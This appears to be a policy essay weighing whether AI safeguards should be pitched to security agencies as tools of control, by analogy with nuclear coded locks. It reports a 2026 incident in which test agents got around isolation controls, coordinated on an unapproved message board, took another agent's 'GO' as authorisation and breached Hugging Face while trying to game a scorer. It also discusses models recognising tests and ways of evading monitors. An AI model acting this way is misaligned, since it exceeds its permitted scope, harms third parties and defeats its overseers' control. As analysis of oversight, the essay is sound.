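1. American officials adopted the coded locks because the locks promised control over other people.
2. The locks reduced the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, whatever the officials wanted from them.
3. AI safeguards resemble the locks in the respects that mattered.
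4. People who want safer AI should therefore offer safeguards to security agencies as tools of control.

The premises alone do not justify selling AI safety as control, because promising control might do more harm than good, or another argument might work just as well. In 1968, Walske got strict limits on accidental detonation without promising anyone control over others.

### The record on motive and effect

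The claim about motive is largely right. All four objectives that Wiesner put to Kennedy concerned control, and none concerned fires or crashes. But the locks were meant to control American officers as well as allies, since Kennedy also paid to lock the bombs on American carriers.

The history offers less evidence about selling safety as control. Holifield and his colleagues already wanted control, so nobody had to persuade them by relabeling a safety device. Agnew came closest to doing this when he saw that a switch designed to make demolition charges safer could be used for control. Kennedy's government gave the resulting locks top priority, while Peurifoy spent years asking to refit bombs that might go off in a fire. This contrast suggests that control sells faster than accident prevention, although Sandia later found no customer for its more advanced locks.

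The locks probably did reduce the risk of unauthorised use, but nobody can say by how much. No lock is known to have stopped an attempted detonation. The locks may also have made officials more willing to take risks, such as resuming deliveries to allied forces or placing weapons nearer the front. If so, keeping more weapons in exposed places offset part of the gain in safety.

The same could happen with AI. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI. Agencies now restrict the data a model can reach and the actions it can take, and the paper expects pressure to relax these restrictions as models improve. A ministry that trusts a model because of a safeguard may therefore give the model more freedom. If the ministry overrates the safeguard, accidents could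 become more likely.

### Weapons, AI agents and the Hugging Face attack

People already use comparisons like this one to argue for particular forms of AI governance, as RAND noted when it compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are more significant than the similarities, because tens of firms in many countries develop AI.

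AI is also harder to inspect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace showing whether a computation was permitted. The United States could put a lock on every bomb because it had built and counted them, but it cannot put one on every copy of a model.

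Control is also more useful for AI than it was for bombs. A bomb has no aims, so it can go off because of a fault or because a person sets it off, and engineers needed a different remedy for each. An AI agent is a model that takes actions on a computer to complete a task, and it can take actions that nobody authorised. A safeguard that blocks unauthorised actions may work whether a spy, an employee or the agent itself attempts them.

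In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

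Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

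Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, but agrees that many agents kept going because of what they had inferred about the scorer. Their inference was wrong, and the attack did not raise their scores.

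Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it was an accident. But it also resembled unauthorised use, because the agents often wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). Malice is therefore a poor test of whether a system needs restraining.

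One exchange between agents resembles the problem of release orders. An agent paused because its instructions did not cover real outside systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A pilot who mistook a rumour for an order would still have needed the code for his bomb. An agent that can make the same mistake needs a barrier that does not depend on its own judgement. Some agents declined to take part, but of the 533 active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent soon joined.

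OpenAI already had safeguards that could have helped, but none of them covered the evaluations in which the attack began. For customers, it used automatic reviews of risky actions, safety classifiers and system prompts, or standing instructions to a model. It also monitored models' reasoning during much of its internal work. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the setup and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

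Both findings come from OpenAI, which by then knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. Even so, they suggest that extending existing safeguards to internal tests could have prevented or limited the accident. CNAS points out more generally that many of the same tools work against both a model that an enemy has tampered with and a model that has learned the wrong goal. This overlap is a better argument for presenting safeguards as control than anything in the history of the locks, because a coded switch did little to make a burning bomb safer.

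But a safeguard that checks who owns a chip or where it is would not have helped in the July incident, because OpenAI was testing its own models. A capable agent can also look for ways around a control, which a bomb cannot do. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

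Testing is harder too, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. CNAS reports that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous model.

Control also does not prevent harm from a system that does its authorised job badly. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American navy jet, killing three people. The batteries were there to shoot at aircraft, so checking whether they had permission to fire would not have revealed that these aircraft were friendly.

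The case for selling control as a way to prevent accidents is therefore strong only for some safeguards, mainly monitoring and limits on what an AI agent can do.

### How the buyer shapes the safeguard

A buyer specifies protection against the hazards it fears and may overlook others. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) calls for a defence and intelligence agenda that goes far beyond checking the safety of private firms' products. It says the United States and its partners should prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. That is a sensible job for an intelligence agency, but a specification based on it would describe terrorists and foreign armies, and might well leave out the risk from an American company's own AI agents during a test.

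The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a similar concern when the British institute changed its name. It explained that "safety" covers harm in general while "security" usually implies an attacker, and warned that the change might narrow the institute's focus. The institute kept funding alignment research, so any narrowing was only partial.

A military buyer may also accept more risk than a safety researcher would. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that appeals to national security can weaken the limits on acceptable risk. For comparison, it cites an American military standard that tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest.

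The AI Now Institute, in its summary of that paper, blames AI technologists for replacing established safety methods with vaguer tests of "capabilities" or "alignment". It says this "safety revisionism" could harm the American military. If that is right, advocates should not assume that the same argument will persuade everyone in the defence establishment. A military safety engineer who already works with hazard limits may want accident prevention for its own sake, but an official hunting smugglers has less reason to.

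CNAS has the most persuasive reply to the worry about specifications, arguing that alignment is a military need because a commander cannot rely on a system that pursues the wrong goal. It wants agencies to test whether their controls would contain a model that was working against its operators. Testers would get the powers the model might have, such as sending emails or reading code, and would look for ways to cause harm undetected.

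A ministry that ran those tests would make preventing a large class of accidents one of its own requirements. But CNAS uses "alignment" to mean only that a system pursues its operators' objectives, so the tests would not guard against reckless orders.

Buyers may also exempt themselves from the safeguards. Strategic Air Command accepted a launch code and, if Blair is right, set it to zeros. OpenAI ran internal evaluations without its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. A security agency could give the same reason for exempting a model it uses for hacking. CNAS expects national security agencies to be among the first to face the risk of a model copying itself to outside computers, because they are likely to use the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Exempting these agencies would leave some of the systems that most need safeguards without them.

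Kennedy's order covered American-held weapons too, which shows that a government can apply such controls to itself. But the order came from a president, and the generals would have left those weapons unlocked. This suggests offering an AI safeguard not only to the agency that will run the models, but also to a head of government or a legislature that wants a check on its agencies. Advocates can also tell a commander that his own AI system might act against his orders, which was never true of a bomb.

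### Distrust and concentrated power

Any device sold as control will look suspicious to the people it controls. The Chinese regulator complained about Nvidia's chips before the United States had required any tracking. A Chinese company that believed a safeguard was a disguised off switch would have reason to avoid or break it, even if it also prevented accidents.

Engineers have proposed devices that both sides could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes adding a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could verify claims about how the chip was used without revealing the user's data, and could also enforce rules if the parties agreed to them. Companies or governments could use the device to check a chip's rough location, the total computing power used to train a model, or the model's test results.

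Several parties could also share control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens this to distributing a veto, much as the Jupiter missiles' second key gave the host country one. Italy, as a host, could see its own officer holding that key, whereas a foreign user of a chip would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and would probably want to inspect both before agreeing to the rules.

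If the United States introduces a device to deny computing power to China, American diplomats will find it hard to persuade Beijing later that the same device protects everyone. Starting with shared rules would be slower and might fail, but it would avoid that problem.

Control over AI also gives its holder more power than control over a bomb's arming circuit. A lock on a bomb could do little except stop the bomb from working, but a government that can switch off AI chips or decide who may use a model could use that power against a rival company, a critic or a foreign hospital.

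In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security agencies to take more control of advanced AI and thinks this is partly justified, but he worries about where the power will go. In his account, a recent executive order gives the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, a central role in deciding which models are a security matter. The government then gets access to a new model before its release. He expects officials to discover that they can delay a release without formally banning it. He also says the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market, and declined to publish its framework for access to advanced models.

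Leicht responds to his own worry by proposing to divide the power. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role, Congress to pass at least a minimal law, and independent evaluators to become good enough that spy agencies cannot claim to be the only experts. He thinks a general campaign against securitisation would fail, because the risks are real and frightened officials will act on them.

Leicht's argument supports working with security agencies more than it supports presenting safety to them as control. If he is right that the agencies will get involved in AI anyway, advocates have less reason to sell them control and would do better to bargain over its terms, such as who can appeal a decision and what the agency must publish. If he is wrong, a successful sales pitch might bring about the concentration of power he fears.

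### Securitisation, rivalry and secrecy

The nuclear case is a poor guide to what happens when a civilian technology becomes a security matter. Nuclear weapons were military from the start, so describing a lock as a means of control did not change who governed the weapons. Most AI systems are commercial products, and describing them as threats could change who governs them.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. As *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, securitisation usually depends on the perception of an existential threat, a sense of urgency and a readiness to bypass normal political rules. Exceptional measures seem legitimate once someone has persuaded others that a threat is existential, whether or not it is real. Governments may use this to justify authoritarian measures.

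The theory is also about whose survival is at stake. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued for a security policy centred on the survival of humanity, not just of individual states. In later work, he concluded that whether states act together against threats to humanity's survival depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. An AI accident could harm both Americans and Chinese, so both governments have a reason to prevent one. Presenting AI safety as a way to control China makes that shared interest harder to see.

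Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that, similarly, the great powers' talk of national security gave intellectual support to nuclear deterrence and obscured the alternative of protecting civilisation as a whole. But talk of humanity also has risks. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked, in response to Sears, whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An agency that claims to protect everyone may be no easier to hold to account than one that protects a single country.

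*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more optimistic about rivalry. It notes that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and suggests that if the United States guards its AI chips like fissile material, China may do the same. This is plausible for safeguards against terrorists, or against AI agents that nobody controls, because both governments lose if those safeguards fail. It is much less plausible for a safeguard meant to keep China short of chips. An advocate can therefore work with security agencies without worsening the rivalry only if the proposed safeguard addresses a threat that the rival also fears.

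Secrecy is harder to avoid. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's systems.

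Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Leicht thinks many people would have been much less comfortable if an intelligence agency had been given this access instead.

The history of the Goldsboro crash gives his concern some support. Parker Jones wrote his alarmed review of the bomb's single switch in 1969, but the public learned of it only decades later, through Schlosser's request.

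Much of what other developers need to know about a break-in is not sensitive, though a security agency could reasonably object that a full account would help the next attacker. OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled an incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Another company can use that finding to improve its own reporting, and it is of almost no use to a hacker. An agreement with an agency could protect technical details while requiring it to publish failures of this kind.

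### One chip licence, offered in two ways

A licence for AI chips is the nearest AI equivalent of a coded lock, so it is a good test of how much the sales pitch matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a temporary cryptographic key that lets a chip do a set amount of work. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. The paper suggests these licences for chips exported to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert them.

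*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip to make the off-switch hard to bypass. It defends the idea both as protection against theft and diversion and as a precaution in case a developer finds that a common way of building AI leads to power-seeking systems. An adviser could therefore honestly offer the same hardware for either purpose, though the programmes around it would probably be quite different.

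| | Offered as control over foreign users | Offered as accident prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exported chips, especially in countries with a smuggling problem | Chips that run the most capable models, including American developers' internal tests |
| Testing | Can a well-funded smuggler forge a key or bypass the lock? | Can staff stop a running agent in time, and does the stop cause other harm? |
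| Key-holder | The Commerce Department, or a chipmaker acting for it | Safety staff on duty, with an outside body that can also stop a run |
| Exemptions | American companies, close allies and the US armed forces | Systems such as hospital scanners, where a sudden stop could injure someone |
| After a failure | Investigate the buyer and refuse new licences | Find the cause and tell other developers |

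The exemptions would differ most. A programme aimed at foreign users would probably exempt the American developers and armed forces that run some of the most capable models. Even if it stopped every smuggler, it would probably not have covered the chips that OpenAI used in July.

The right length for a licence would also depend on whether it is meant to stop smuggling or accidents. If each chip in a fleet of 100,000 needs a new licence every 30 days, the fleet needs about 3,300 renewals a day, and a smuggled chip becomes useless within a month. But the most active part of the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. If a three-day accident begins at a random point in a 30-day licence, the chance that the licence runs out before the accident ends is only one in ten. Even then, someone would have to know to refuse the renewal.

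Accident prevention would call for something closer to OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Licences that lasted 30 minutes would require 4.8 million renewals a day for the same fleet. If one renewal in a million failed by mistake, the system would stop a working chip about five times a day, compared with about once every 300 days for 30-day licences. Chip licences therefore raise the same always/never problem as nuclear weapons, and a designer would probably prefer longer licences combined with a separate command to stop a chip at once.

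Neither arrangement helps if nobody notices the accident. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A key would have been no use during those eight days, whether it was held in Washington or at the next desk. To address accidents, the adviser would have to sell monitoring along with the licence, although an export-control official might see no need to pay for it.

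### Questions to settle before making an offer

Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy, which set out what a lock could do and left the choice of purpose to the president, is a good model for an adviser. An adviser who did the same with an AI safeguard could emphasise control without hiding an interest in accidents. The adviser should first settle several questions:

- **Which real incidents would it have stopped?** If the answer includes smuggling cases but not the attack on Hugging Face, the adviser should not call it accident prevention.
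- **Does it cover the buyer and its suppliers?** The adviser should ask for internal tests and government systems to be included at the start, because an exemption may be hard to remove later.
- **Who can stop a system, who can restart it, and who can overrule them?** In an accident, the person who notices the problem may have only minutes to act. Restarting can wait for more people to agree.
- **How much disruption will the buyer tolerate?** If false alarms are too frequent, operators will look for a way to neutralise the safeguard.
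- **Who will test it, and what will they publish?** A test against human thieves says little about whether the safeguard can contain an agent.
- **Would the people it restrains accept it if they read the original proposal?** If not, the adviser should assume that they will eventually read it.
- **What happens if the buyer loses interest in control?** A safeguard that also has to prevent accidents needs a budget and a responsible office that do not depend on the current rivalry with China.
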